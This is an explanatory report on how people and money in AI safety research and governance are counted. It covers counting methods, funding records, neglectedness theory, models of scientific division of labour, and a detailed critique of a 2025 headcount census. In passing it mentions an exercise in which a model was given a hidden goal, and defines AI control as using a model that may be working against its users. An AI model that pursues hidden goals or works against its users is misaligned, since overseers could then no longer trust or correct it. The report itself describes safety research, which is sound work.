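# How people and money are distributed across AI safety research and governance

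## What it means to map AI safety work

AI safety is work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including the loss of human control over it. The field is young and small. *Loss of control*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, puts the number of people working on major AI risks at "a few thousand". They work in AI companies, universities, government institutes and charities. Since the late 2010s, some of them have tried to map the field, which means working out how many people it has, who pays for their work, and what share of the people, money or output goes to each kind of work. Those shares make up the field's safety portfolio.

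The maps often differ by large factors, and much of the difference comes from the method of counting, so it helps to know the methods before looking at the numbers.

### Kinds of work

Technical AI safety is research on making AI systems behave as intended and on testing whether they do. In March 2025, for example, the AI company Anthropic published an exercise in which one group hid a goal inside a language model and others, who had not been told the goal, uncovered it. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a 2026 history of the field built on a table of 323 dated events, calls this the first real audit game. Two branches of technical research appear constantly in the maps. Interpretability explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Evaluations test what a model can do, or tends to do, to help assess its risks.

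AI governance is work on the laws, policies, standards and institutions that shape how people build and use AI. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies each promised to publish a safety framework with risk thresholds. Governance work includes drafting such promises and checking whether companies keep them.

Advocacy tries to persuade the public or lawmakers. For example, the Alliance for Secure AI Action, which has nine staff, launched a six-figure advertising campaign in 2025, according to *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* (2026), a contractor's notes from several weeks of listing every organisation in the field. Field-building brings people into AI safety and supports them once they join. The training programmes MATS and SPAR, for instance, pair newcomers with mentors for a first research project, according to *Math for AI safety* (2026), which is written for mathematicians considering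 the field.

Organisations also move between these kinds of work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest groups in the field, turned from mathematical research to communications and policy in 2024, so maps that still list it under technical research are out of date.

### What a map can count

People are usually counted in full-time equivalents (FTEs), where two half-time workers make one FTE. Staff pages are hard to convert into FTEs. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* found one person in senior positions at four organisations, and noted that contractors, including its own writer, appear in no organisation's headcount. Some organisations work only partly on AI safety. Non-Trivial, an incubator for young researchers, spends an estimated 10–25% of its money and effort on people working on AI risk, and the rest on subjects such as climate and global health. Even a perfect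 headcount would count a first-year trainee the same as the head of a laboratory.

Public grant records give dates and amounts, but they leave out the safety teams that AI companies pay for themselves, and they can count the same dollar twice when one funder gives through another. Manifund, a platform that passes donations on to projects, warns in its digest of funders, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), that some money may appear in more than one row, though not enough to change the overall picture. A single large grant can also skew the totals. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) mentions a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder. That equals two-fifths of everything Coefficient Giving gave to AI safety in 2025, so the grant's year and category will look unusually well funded.

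Published papers are public and easy to search, but many kinds of safety work, such as training courses and briefings for ministers, never produce one. Even within research, *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* cautions that counting accepted conference papers leaves out workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, which make up much of the field's writing. Keyword searches can overcount, because one paper can match several research directions. *A genealogy of AI safety* found that adding up the separate searches inflated the total, so it ran a single combined search to count each paper once.

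**Organisations and research agendas.** A research agenda is a line of research with a shared problem and method, usually pursued by several people. Lists of agendas or organisations show what exists but are a poor measure of how much work is being done, since a two-person group and a fifty-person institute each get one entry. Some entries represent almost no work. The mapping for *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* found many websites with a statement about the importance of the problem, a contact address and no sign of later activity.

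How prominent an organisation looks on a map of AI safety work depends on whether the map counts money, people, papers or organisations. Safe Superintelligence, a company founded by the former OpenAI scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion and had an estimated 50 employees by spring 2026, but its public output consisted of a 217-word statement and a link for job applicants. It would dominate a map of money but would not appear on one of papers. The China AI Safety and Development Association, a network that represents several Chinese institutes abroad, has no staff and almost no budget, so it would appear only on a map of organisations.

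### Three choices that fix the result

Anyone mapping AI safety work has to decide what counts as safety. *Brainrot* (2026) uses a broad definition and counts over 2,000 AI safety papers at leading AI conferences in 2025, about 12% of the papers it examined. The most common topics are information hazards, discrimination and hate speech. A reader who cares mainly about loss of human control would exclude many of those papers.

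Another way to identify safety work is by who wrote it. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) adds work from a list of 35 laboratories and a number of named individuals to an existing collection of safety papers. This avoids arguments over topic, but the result depends on who is on the list. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* found a known safety organisation or funder behind only 150 of 954 safety papers in 2026. The true number is probably somewhat higher, since affiliations are easy to miss, but a map drawn only from such a list would still leave out most of the papers.

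The next decision is how finely to divide the work. In *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, Benjamin Hilton of 80,000 Hours (2022) estimated that about two-thirds of the people in the field did technical research and the rest did strategy and policy research or advocacy. *A genealogy of AI safety* divides the work into 18 directions. Using so few categories as Hilton did makes technical research look well staffed and hides the gaps within it. Spreading the same number of people across many categories will always make some look nearly empty. An empty category may be a neglected opportunity or an idea that researchers considered and dropped, and the count alone can't show which.

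Finally, an organisation may do several kinds of work, and whoever is counting has to give it one label, give it several, or split it between categories. This choice can move very large sums from one category to another. In *A genealogy of AI safety*, field-building is the largest category of grants, at $326.1 million, partly because it includes the money for the British government taskforce that grew into the UK AI Security Institute. The institute tests AI models, so someone else could reasonably count a good part of its budget as evaluations, which would reduce the total for field-building.

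### A worked example

A hypothetical organisation of 40 people has 15 interpretability researchers, 15 evaluators and 10 policy staff. In one year, the interpretability researchers publish 12 conference papers. The evaluators publish only 6, because much of their work goes privately to the companies whose models they test. The policy staff publish 2 and spend the rest of their time on memos and meetings.

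| Method of counting | Interpretability | Evaluations | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label ("interpretability") | 40 people (100%) | 0 | 0 |
| Three labels, whole staff under each | 40 people (33%) | 40 people (33%) | 40 people (33%) |
| Staff split by job | 15 people (37.5%) | 15 people (37.5%) | 10 people (25%) |
| Papers | 12 papers (60%) | 6 papers (30%) | 2 papers (10%) |

Only the third row shows how the staff spend their time. The label in the one-label row is arbitrary, because the interpretability and evaluation teams are the same size. The three-label row adds up to 120 people, although the organisation has only 40. The paper row is accurate about papers but understates the effort spent on policy, which accounts for a tenth of the papers and a quarter of the organisation's work.

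These errors carry over to the whole field. Suppose 60 other people work in it, 20 on each of the three subjects. If the counter splits the staff of the 40-person organisation by subject, the field of 100 has 35 people in interpretability, 35 in evaluations and 30 in policy. If the counter labels the whole organisation "interpretability", the figures become 60, 20 and 20. A newcomer using the second map would conclude that evaluations have a third as many people as interpretability, when the two are equal, and might choose a career on that basis.

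Some of these mistakes will cancel out over a hundred organisations. But labelling each organisation by its largest team consistently undercounts the work of small teams, and policy teams inside research laboratories are usually small.

Dividing staff among causes also takes judgement, especially when their work supports everyone else's. Coefficient Giving employs about 180 people and funds a dozen causes. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, about 30 of the 70 staff who work on grants seem to focus on AI safety, and including a share of operations and other shared staff brings the AI safety total to 70. A map could therefore reasonably show 30, 70 or 180 people for this funder.

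### Pledges, commitments, totals and grants

Money needs a further distinction, because a dollar can appear in the records at several stages before anyone spends it.

A pledge is a public statement of what a donor intends to give, and most of the money may never be paid. The standard example is the FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange. *A genealogy of AI safety* compares the fund's launch pledge of about $160 million with the $18.7 million in named AI safety grants it paid out before the exchange collapsed in November 2022. The comparison is a little unfair, since the fund also supported causes other than AI. Forecasts need the same caution because they don't record actual payments. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists the OpenAI Foundation at $0 for 2025 and a forecast $250 million for 2026.

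A commitment is firmer because the funder has approved a sum and will pay it over time. In 2019 Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025) committed $55 million over five years to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy institute at Georgetown University. A map might show the full $55 million in 2019 or $11 million in each of the five years.

A yearly total is the amount a funder gave to all recipients in a year, such as the $400 million that the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* reports for Coefficient Giving in 2025. It shows the scale of funding but is almost no help in seeing where the money went. That requires itemised grants, each with a named funder, recipient and amount. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* is a good example. It lists $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026, each for 12 months, to support dialogues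 between scientists from different countries on AI risk. Open Philanthropy's *Safe AI Forum operating expenses* records two grants to the same recipient totalling $1,167,513.

Yearly totals and itemised grants cover overlapping money, so adding them together would count some of it twice. In *A genealogy of AI safety*, Open Philanthropy's itemised grants add up to $176.8 million and its yearly totals to about $304.5 million. The same dataset lists $268.5 million of venture capital in safety startups separately from both, because investors expect their money back.

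### From rough totals to databases

Early counts were meant to show how little anyone was spending on AI safety. The Centre for Effective Altruism put the field's spending in 2017 at about $9 million. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, and many of the field's early donors came from it.) In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated that the world spent between $10 million and $50 million on reducing AI risk in 2020. Ord liked to say that humanity spends less on securing its long-term potential than on ice cream, a line that NTI's *Risky Business* reports from one of his talks. The comparison holds at either end of his range, so the argument didn't need a more precise estimate.

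80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021) went further and tried to estimate how money and workers were divided among causes. It covered only donors and workers who identified with effective altruism, and it put AI risk's share at $40 million in 2019, or 10% of the movement's $416 million. Most of the data came from Open Philanthropy's grants, averaged over 2017–2019 to reduce the effect of uneven yearly giving, with guesses for smaller donors. Even after averaging, Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in March 2017 supplied a quarter of the AI figure, unless the article's "minor adjustments" removed it.

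The author then added the value of people's labour to the funding. About 430 highly engaged members of the movement worked on AI. At an assumed $100,000 per person per year, their labour was worth $43 million, which brought AI to $83 million, or 13% of the combined portfolio. The author warned that the $100,000 could be wrong by a factor of ten. AI's share would change little, from about 10% at $10,000 per person to about 17% at $1 million. Global health had plenty of money and few people, so its share would fall from 42% to 11% over the same range. Combining money and labour is therefore safer for AI than for global health.

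Hilton used figures of about $50 million for 2020 and 300 people for 2022, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 to 1,500 for the headcount. He counted only people working directly on existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of human power. He left out people still training for such work and the time he spent writing about it.

The later efforts are larger and more detailed. A 2025 headcount came to 1,100 people, and in 2026 *Announcing Trace* described a database of more than 4,500 grants. Much of the mapping is still done privately and duplicated. *We're building grantmaking ai public funding infrastructure*, a 2026 proposal for a shared public database, says that every funder "independently reconstructs the same map of the ecosystem".

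## Why a map might lead people to neglected work

People who publish maps of the field usually hope that newcomers who can see all of it will choose a part that needs help. Adding researchers to an area usually brings diminishing returns, because the first few take the most promising problems and later arrivals work on what remains. An important area with few people in it is therefore a good place for the next person to go.

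Newcomers can't easily tell which areas are neglected. They know the laboratories in the news and the jobs employers advertise, and both are most common where the field is already large. If newcomers choose work this way, crowded areas become more crowded. A public count of the people and money in each area would let them find the neglected ones and work there.

Any of these steps could be wrong, and people who know about a gap may still not want to fill it. Almost all the theory and evidence on the question comes from outside AI safety, mainly from work on how scientists choose their projects.

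### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

The usual terms for comparing areas come from philanthropy. In 2012 GiveWell, a nonprofit that evaluates charities, argued that most foundations choose their causes by passion and think hard only about what to fund within them. It guessed that the choice of cause explains most of the difference in how much good foundations do. GiveWell saw a shortage of other strong funders as one sign of a promising cause, since a large foundation already working there has probably found many of the best opportunities. But it thought this reasoning was only partly right, because a cause whose existing funders keep getting excellent results may well have room for more.

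By May 2014 GiveWell had settled on three main criteria: importance, tractability and crowdedness. *Narrowing down U.S. policy areas* defines importance as the humanitarian benefit of a small, medium or large policy victory, and tractability as the prospect of winning one. Crowdedness is how much advocacy already pushes for similar goals, and whether it leaves gaps that a new funder could fill. Staff could judge all three only roughly. They noted that a policy area can be crowded in some respects but not others, with plenty of academic research but little think-tank work. A map that counts only papers would make such an area look crowded and miss the shortage of think-tank work.

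GiveWell Labs, the project behind these criteria, later became Coefficient Giving, whose *Strategic Cause Selection* calls the crowdedness criterion neglectedness. Over the past decade, the funder has put more weight on importance and somewhat less on tractability, which it finds hard to predict. It doesn't require a cause to be neglected, because it can find good opportunities in crowded areas that are important enough. Its example of attention out of proportion to need is cancer, which causes about eight times as many deaths as tuberculosis but receives about 100 times as much research funding, or roughly twelve times as much per death.

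80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* applies the same ideas to careers. It uses "scale" for importance and "solvability" for tractability, and adds personal fit, which is how well the work suits the person choosing it. In 2017 the organisation defined solvability as the percentage of a problem that doubling resources would be expected to solve, according to *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*. A doubling might reduce the damage by 10–100% where progress is easy, but solve only another 1% where it is slow.

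### A model with two areas

That definition suggests a simple model. Suppose n people working in an area produce a value of a × ln(n), where ln is the natural logarithm and a combines the area's importance and tractability. Doubling the number of people then adds about 0.69a, whether the area grows from 10 people to 20 or from 500 to 1,000. One more person adds about a/n, which is the marginal value of joining.

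A hypothetical field has two areas. The large one has 300 people and a = 3. The small one has 20 people and a = 1. One more person adds 3/300 = 0.01 in the large area and 1/20 = 0.05 in the small one. A newcomer who is equally good at both kinds of work therefore does five times as much good in the small area, even though a is three times as high in the large one.

The field does best when nobody could add more by moving to the other area, which happens when the number of people in each area is proportional to a. For these 320 people, the best split is 240 in the large area and 80 in the small one, which makes the marginal value 0.0125 in both. The small area now has a sixteenth of the field rather than the quarter that would be best.

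If 100 newcomers read the same map and all join the small area, it grows to 120 people and its marginal value falls to 1/120, or about 0.008, which is below the large area's 0.01. The first 80 were right to go there, but about 15 of the other 20 should have joined the large area. The table compares this outcome with other ways the 100 newcomers might divide between the two areas.

| What the 100 newcomers do | People in the large area | People in the small area | Value the newcomers add |
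|---|---|---|---|
| All join the large area | 400 | 20 | 0.86 |
| Spread out in proportion to present size | 394 | 26 | 1.08 |
| All join the small area | 300 | 120 | 1.79 |
| Best possible split | 315 | 105 | 1.80 |

If all the newcomers join the small area, they overshoot the best split but still achieve over 99% of what it would, and far more than they would by copying the existing distribution. Joining the small area stays better than copying until about 340 newcomers arrive, which is more people than the whole field had to begin with. In the model, though, the small area can absorb five newcomers for every person already there, and few real areas could.

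An out-of-date map is a bigger problem for the individual reader. Someone who arrives after the 100 newcomers but still has the old map expects to add 0.05 and adds a sixth of that. If 40 people a year join the small area, following the map is right for two years and wrong afterwards. A map becomes misleading sooner when more people follow it. A single funder can also make a map out of date. Philanthropists were spending about $10–15 million a year on lead poisoning before Coefficient Giving launched a fund for it in 2024, and the fund deployed $42 million in its first year. A map needs a date, and an estimate of how fast each area is growing would make it more useful.

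Funders can also respond to what individuals do. The blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2014) points out that some donors move their money to wherever the next dollar does the most good. If a supporter gives extra to one of the charities that GiveWell recommends, GiveWell may direct other donors elsewhere because that charity now needs less. The same could happen with careers. If a funder keeps the areas of AI safety in balance, a researcher who joins a small area frees money for the others, so the choice of area matters less than it seems. A map is most useful to individuals in parts of the field where no funder does this.

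### How scientists divide themselves between projects

Nobody knows in advance which approach will work, which would be a reason to spread people out even without diminishing returns. *The simple economics of research portfolios* concludes that society should generally keep several projects going on any problem worth pursuing, unless the advantages of concentrating on one outweigh the benefits of diversification. Philosophers of science have asked whether scientists who choose for themselves will spread out in this way.

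Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines a community of chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, or they can guess and build physical models. Everyone agrees that crystallography is more likely to work. If each chemist picks the more promising method, they all pick crystallography, and the community has nothing to fall back on if it fails.

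In one version of Kitcher's model, a method with n people working on it has a p(1 − e^(−kn)) chance of success. This chance rises quickly at first and then levels off at p, the method's highest possible chance. The number k measures how quickly the chance rises as people are added. Kitcher also assumes, to keep the algebra simple, that the two methods can't both succeed. With 100 chemists, highest possible chances of 0.5 and 0.3, and k = 0.1 for both methods, the community has a 50% chance of success if everyone works on the better method. The best split puts 53 chemists on the better method and 47 on the other, which raises the chance to 79%.

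Chemists who care only about winning a prize would get close to this. Each weighs a method's chance of success against the number of people competing for the credit, and switches if the other method offers better odds of winning. With the same numbers, they settle at 63 to 37, and the community's chance of success is still 79%. *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (Strevens 2003) uses similar reasoning to explain why science credits a discovery to whoever makes it first. The rule directs effort efficiently among research programmes when a second success would add little.

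Both arguments work only if scientists know how many people are working on each project. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, tested what happens when they don't. They simulated 500 scientists choosing between two projects with the same reward and the same maximum chance of success, but one project needed more people to reach that chance. Each scientist could see what others were doing only within a certain radius, with distance representing lack of communication. At a radius of about 24 units, all the scientists could see each other, and they divided themselves well. At 12 units or less, most chose the easier project, although the community was large enough that the best division would have put most of them on the harder one. Below 7 units, nobody worked on the harder project. Scientists who saw only a few colleagues on the easier project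 overestimated how much they would add by joining it.

This is the best theoretical support for making maps, since a map lets each person see more of what others are working on. Muldoon and Weisberg doubt that real scientists could do better than the simulated ones by treating the colleagues they know as a sample of the field, because people mostly know others who do similar work. Scientists would also need to know the field's total size, which a headcount provides. In the simulations, disagreement about the projects' difficulty did less damage than missing information about other people's choices. When the 500 scientists could see everyone's choices but disagreed about difficulty, between 1% and 12% ended up on the wrong project.

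Information about other people's work can also make things worse. *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) models a research topic as a grid of 10,201 squares, each representing one approach to the topic. Two hills on the grid mark the approaches that would yield significant results. "Followers" move towards squares where others have already found something, "mavericks" avoid squares that others have visited, and "controls" ignore everyone else. In the simulations, 400 followers found an average of 17% of the significant approaches in 1,000 rounds, while 400 controls found 24% in 500 rounds and 400 mavericks found 90% in 200 rounds. A map might therefore do harm if its readers use it to follow everyone else.

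The same simulations suggest that a few scientists who make unusual choices, called mavericks, can help the others. Adding 10 mavericks to 400 followers raised the share of significant approaches found from 17% to 28%, partly because the mavericks opened paths that followers could use. Weisberg and Muldoon think the ideal community has a few mavericks and many followers, because mavericks can't borrow as many techniques or tools from their neighbours and so cost more. Thoma replies in *The Epistemic Division of Labor Revisited* that Weisberg and Muldoon's results don't show this. In their simulations, a community made up entirely of mavericks did better than any mixture, and followers spent much of their time repeating published work, which real scientists have little reason to do. In Thoma's revised model, a mixture does help, provided that scientists know enough about work unlike their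 own and are flexible enough to change topic. A map can provide that knowledge, but it can't make scientists more flexible.

### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

The best evidence on flexibility comes from medical research. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) examines how scientists responded when the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) offered money for research on particular subjects. Each competition set aside roughly $2–3 million for a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. The data ran from 2002 to 2009, according to ACSH's *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?*. Myers measured how close each topic was to a scientist's earlier work by comparing the wording of the NIH's call for proposals with the abstracts of the scientist's papers.

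The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that scientists mostly entered competitions close to their existing work. More money attracted more applicants, but similarity to their existing work mattered much more. Being in the top percentile of similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

Myers estimated how much money scientists would want in return for changing direction by comparing the funding on offer with how far they would have to move. Myers (2019), in *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, puts the figure at roughly $4 million for a 30% change in a scientist's work, more than any of the NIH's common grants pay. According to the abstract of an earlier version, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), a change of one standard deviation, "a qualitatively small difference", takes four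 times the funding, or an extra $1 million a year. In the published abstract, Myers says only that a small change requires a substantial amount, so the dollar figures are best read as rough.

Myers also tested whether the grants changed what the winners did, by comparing them with scientists whose equally good proposals lost because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the aims of the competition. Both effects faded after four to five years. Still, the productivity of the scientists who pursued these grants may have more than made up for the extra cost of getting them to change direction.

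These were established biomedical researchers. Most people entering AI safety have much less past work to leave behind, so they are probably easier to redirect, and a map is more likely to influence a student than a professor. An experienced researcher might benefit more from a map that shows which neglected topics are close to their current one.

Nobody appears to have published a study of whether a map changed anyone's choice of career in AI safety. Myers's work is about money, whereas a map offers only information. A training programme could test the question fairly easily by showing a current map to a random half of its participants before they choose a topic, then comparing what the two halves are working on a year later.

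### Objections to choosing by neglect

An area may have few people because those who looked at it decided it wasn't worth pursuing. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* makes this point about funders, who may know something about a cause that an outsider doesn't. In the two-area model, if everyone had already chosen well, the number of people in each area would be proportional to a and the marginal value would be the same everywhere, so a small headcount would give a newcomer no reason to choose an area. For example, a newcomer would do well to ask why the Machine Intelligence Research Institute turned away from mathematical research before trying to fill the gap.

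One reply is to look for areas that are neglected for reasons unrelated to their promise, such as most funders having different values. Another is to examine the area directly. *Against neglectedness* argues that even a shallow investigation is much better evidence than neglectedness. That is probably right, but nobody can investigate every area, and a map helps people decide which ones to examine. The investigation doesn't always need to be precise. In the model, joining the small area is better unless its value of *a* is less than a fifteenth of the large area's. If the small area had 150 people instead of 20, the reader would need to know whether its *a* was more than half the large area's, which is much harder to judge.

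Some areas have too few people for a newcomer to be useful. In *A cause can be too neglected*, saulius describes once seeing it as an advantage that almost nobody worked on issues such as the treatment of baitfish, and later seeing it as a disadvantage too. The first person to work on an issue has to fill the gap in knowledge with no earlier work to build on. In AI safety that person may also have no mentor, and surveys of the field report that mentors are scarce. The a/n formula doesn't account for these difficulties and gives its highest values to the areas with the fewest people.

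Kitcher also considered this case, using a second formula in which progress is slow until enough people have joined. Suppose a method needs 20 people to reach its best chance of success. One person gives it less than 1% of that chance, and ten people give it half. Now suppose that 100 chemists all use a method with a 50% chance of success, so each has a 0.5% chance of winning the prize. A chemist who moves alone to an untried method, whose best chance is 30%, has only about a 0.2% chance of winning. If three move together, each has about a 0.6% chance. No one will move first, although a small group would gain by moving together. Kitcher's solution is for the heads of laboratories to move and take their students with them.

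In AI safety, a funder or an experienced researcher could play that part by starting a team in an empty area. Coefficient Giving has found that the first dollars in a truly neglected field can go especially far, but it holds off on entering some areas when it can't find the right person to lead the work. A newcomer choosing alone would usually do better in an area with a few established people than in one with none.

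**Personal fit** can also outweigh neglect. A gifted mathematician with no interest in politics may do little good in an understaffed policy team. In the model, however, a newcomer would have to be more than five times as productive in the large area to do more good there. That threshold falls as the small area grows, reaching 1.25 times once it has 80 people. Newcomers rarely know their own fit that accurately, and may need to try a kind of work to find out. A map can at least suggest kinds they would not otherwise have tried.

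A map might divide the large area of 300 people into 15 narrow topics of 20 people each. If the topics are equally promising, dividing the area's importance among them gives each an a of 0.2, and one more person still adds 0.2/20 = 0.01. A reader who looks only at headcounts would see 16 equally neglected areas, even though one more person would add five times as much in the small area as in any of the others.

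Broad categories can also hide neglected work. *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* argues that a good solution may have few people working on it even when the problem as a whole is well staffed. It also concedes that solutions are harder to list than problems because there are more of them, and that nobody can list the ones no one has thought of yet. A newcomer who rejects a large area because many people already work in it could miss a topic inside it that has very few.

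## Counting people who work on AI safety

A newcomer who wants to choose an area because few people work in it needs to know how many people work there. The most detailed public count is Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, posted in September 2025. It lists organisations, estimates the staff of each, and arrives at about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical work, which here means governance, policy research and advocacy. McAleese's similar count in 2022 found about 300 and 100. On these figures, the field almost tripled in three years.

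The census includes its full tables, so anyone can add up the rows and see what the totals are made of.

### How the census was made

McAleese looked for organisations with Gemini Deep Research, a Google tool that searches the web and writes a report, and then visited their websites. Ryan Kidd of the training programme MATS also shared data. For each organisation, McAleese looked at the team page, LinkedIn and published work, then made an intuitive guess of how many people to count. For the large AI companies, one approach was to read their research agendas and publications and estimate how many people worked full-time on safety. Many non-technical organisations also do other work, so McAleese guessed what fraction of their staff to count.

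Many of the staff counts are round figures, which suggests guesswork. Of the 66 technical organisations still active, 20 are listed with exactly 5 or exactly 10 staff. The 2022 count gave a range for each organisation, and its technical total was 277, with a range of 99 to 558. That range is too wide because it adds up all the lowest guesses and all the highest ones, although errors at different organisations would partly cancel. The 2025 census gives no range. If its errors were proportionally as large, the technical total could be from about 215 to 1,215.

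The definition of AI safety also seems to have loosened. In 2022 McAleese defined it as work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, and excluded problems such as bias and the safety of self-driving cars. The 2025 post gives no definition, but McAleese told readers in a reply that the post covers organisations that focus on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people) or contribute significantly to it. Its list includes the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, which study the effects of AI on society much more broadly. Some of the growth since 2022 therefore comes from counting more kinds of work.

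### Technical work by category

The technical table lists 69 organisations with 629 FTEs. Three of them closed or stopped technical work in 2024: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and a research group at New York University. Without them, the total is 604 FTEs.

| Category | Active organisations | FTEs | Share of FTEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous technical research | 15 | 190 | 31% |
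| Interpretability | 10 | 122 | 20% |
| Evaluations | 3 | 100 | 17% |
| Language-model safety | 14 | 82 | 14% |
| Reinforcement-learning safety | 3 | 29 | 5% |
| AI security | 5 | 21 | 3% |
| AI control | 2 | 11 | 2% |
| Multi-agent alignment | 2 | 11 | 2% |
| Interdisciplinary | 2 | 10 | 2% |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 8 | 1% |
| Seven smaller categories | 7 | 20 | 3% |

Reinforcement-learning safety deals with systems that learn by trial and reward. AI control is research on how to use a model safely even if it is working against its users. Multi-agent alignment covers interactions between several AI systems, and agent foundations is the mathematical theory of idealised agents.

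The table originally listed Apart Research twice, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40. Its rows added up to 649, but the total printed underneath was 645. After a reader spotted the duplicate, McAleese replaced the two rows with a single row of 30. The rows now add up to 629, which matches the text, but the printed total is still 645. An error of 20 people hardly matters in a total of about 600, but it would matter in a small category such as AI control, which has fewer than 20 people.

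The three categories with the most organisations are miscellaneous research, language-model safety and interpretability. By FTEs, interpretability is second, evaluations third and language-model safety fourth, although the post says the same three categories are largest on both measures. The three evaluations organisations are large. The UK AI Security Institute has 50 FTEs in the table, and the independent testing groups METR and Apollo Research have 31 and 19. Language-model safety has almost five times as many organisations as evaluations but fewer people, so counting organisations overstates its relative size.

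Interpretability ranks second because the census puts all 40 of Anthropic's safety researchers in that category, although the company also does other kinds of safety research. They make up a third of the category. Moving all 40 to language-model safety would swap the two categories' totals, leaving 122 people in language-model safety and 82 in interpretability. An even split would give each category 102. One reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, compared with 30 in the table, and McAleese accepted that the figures for both Google DeepMind and Anthropic might be too low.

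The largest category, miscellaneous research, has 190 people and is the least informative. McAleese describes it as mostly experimental work that doesn't fit elsewhere, such as scalable oversight (supervising AI systems on tasks that people can't easily check) and adversarial robustness (making models withstand inputs designed to make them fail). It includes Google DeepMind's whole team and MATS, which trains researchers in many subjects. Some of these people must work on topics that have their own row in the table, so the counts for the small categories are best read as minimums. If one in ten of them worked on AI control, that category would have 30 people instead of 11. Anyone considering AI control because of its low headcount would therefore benefit from first checking what the miscellaneous organisations are doing.

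Agent foundations is probably undercounted for a different reason. The eight people counted belong to three small organisations, but people can do mathematical theory alone, without a laboratory or an employer. The 2022 count included an estimated 80 people outside the listed organisations, including independent researchers, students and participants in training programmes. This was by far the table's largest row and one of its least certain, with a range of 15 to 150. The 2025 table has no equivalent row, and only two of its rows are for individuals. Even so, the category is small partly because the Machine Intelligence Research Institute changed direction. Its ten technical researchers would have more than doubled the count.

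### Non-technical work by category

| Category | Organisations | FTEs | Share of FTEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 16 | 223 | 46% |
| Research | 17 | 161 | 33% |
| Advocacy | 9 | 79 | 16% |
| Forecasting, whistleblower support and monitoring of AI companies | 3 | 26 | 5% |

These rows add up to 45 organisations and 489 FTEs. The text of the post gives 49 and 500, probably because McAleese added organisations readers suggested and didn't update the table.

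Governance and research are hard to separate. The Centre for the Governance of AI mostly does research, but the table counts its 40 FTEs under governance, while it counts the 20 at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) under research. Moving those 40 to research would make it the larger category, by 201 to 183, so the combined figure of 384 is more reliable than either part. That figure includes 85 people at three government bodies created in 2023 or 2024: the European AI Office (50), the policy side of the UK AI Security Institute (25) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (10). The table lists fewer people in advocacy than in the other two main categories, but it leaves out some large advocacy groups.

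Other estimates contradict some of the census's figures. The census lists ten FTEs for the China AI Safety and Development Association, the network that has no staff according to *AI Safety Ecosystem Research*. It lists 15 for Open Philanthropy, but Manifund's 2026 estimate for the funder, under its new name, was 30 to 70. It also lists ten governance staff each for OpenAI and DeepMind, and none for Anthropic. When a reader objected that the selection of companies was inconsistent, McAleese promised to include more.

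Six organisations appear in both the technical and the non-technical tables, although the technical row for one of them, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, ends in 2024. Listing an organisation twice doesn't double-count anyone if the rows cover different people, as they presumably do for the UK AI Security Institute's 50 technical and 25 policy staff. But the technical table lists five staff at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, under "AI forecasting", and the non-technical table lists 20 under "forecasting", who may include the same five.

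### How much of the growth is real

Matching the 2022 and 2025 lists by name shows where the additional people came from.

| Where the FTEs were counted | Technical, 2022 | Technical, 2025 | Non-technical, 2022 | Non-technical, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations in both counts | 167 | 223 | 76 | 166 |
| Organisations that existed by 2022 but were listed only in 2025 | 0 | 143 | 0 | 128 |
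| Organisations founded since 2023 and listed only in 2025 | 0 | 238 | 0 | 195 |
| People outside the listed organisations | 80 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Organisations that had closed or left the list by 2025 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 277 | 604 | 86 | 489 |

New organisations account for 433 of the people counted in 2025, and most of that is real growth. Another 271 people work at organisations that already existed in 2022 but were missing from that year's list. They were included in 2025 mainly because the search was better and the definition broader, and some of them may have been among the 80 people counted separately in 2022. Technical organisations that appear in both counts grew by about a third in three years, or 10% a year. Most growth in a field like this comes from new organisations, so a count that misses them will quickly go out of date.

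McAleese also fitted curves to the data for 2010 to 2025. The number of technical organisations grew by 24% a year and the number of technical FTEs by 21%. McAleese estimated staff in earlier years by assuming that each organisation had always had its present number of people. The census therefore lists 30 technical safety staff at DeepMind in 2010, the year it was founded. One reader who remembered the field in 2015 would have guessed that at most 30 people were researching existential risk from AI. The table implies 56, which McAleese agreed was too high.

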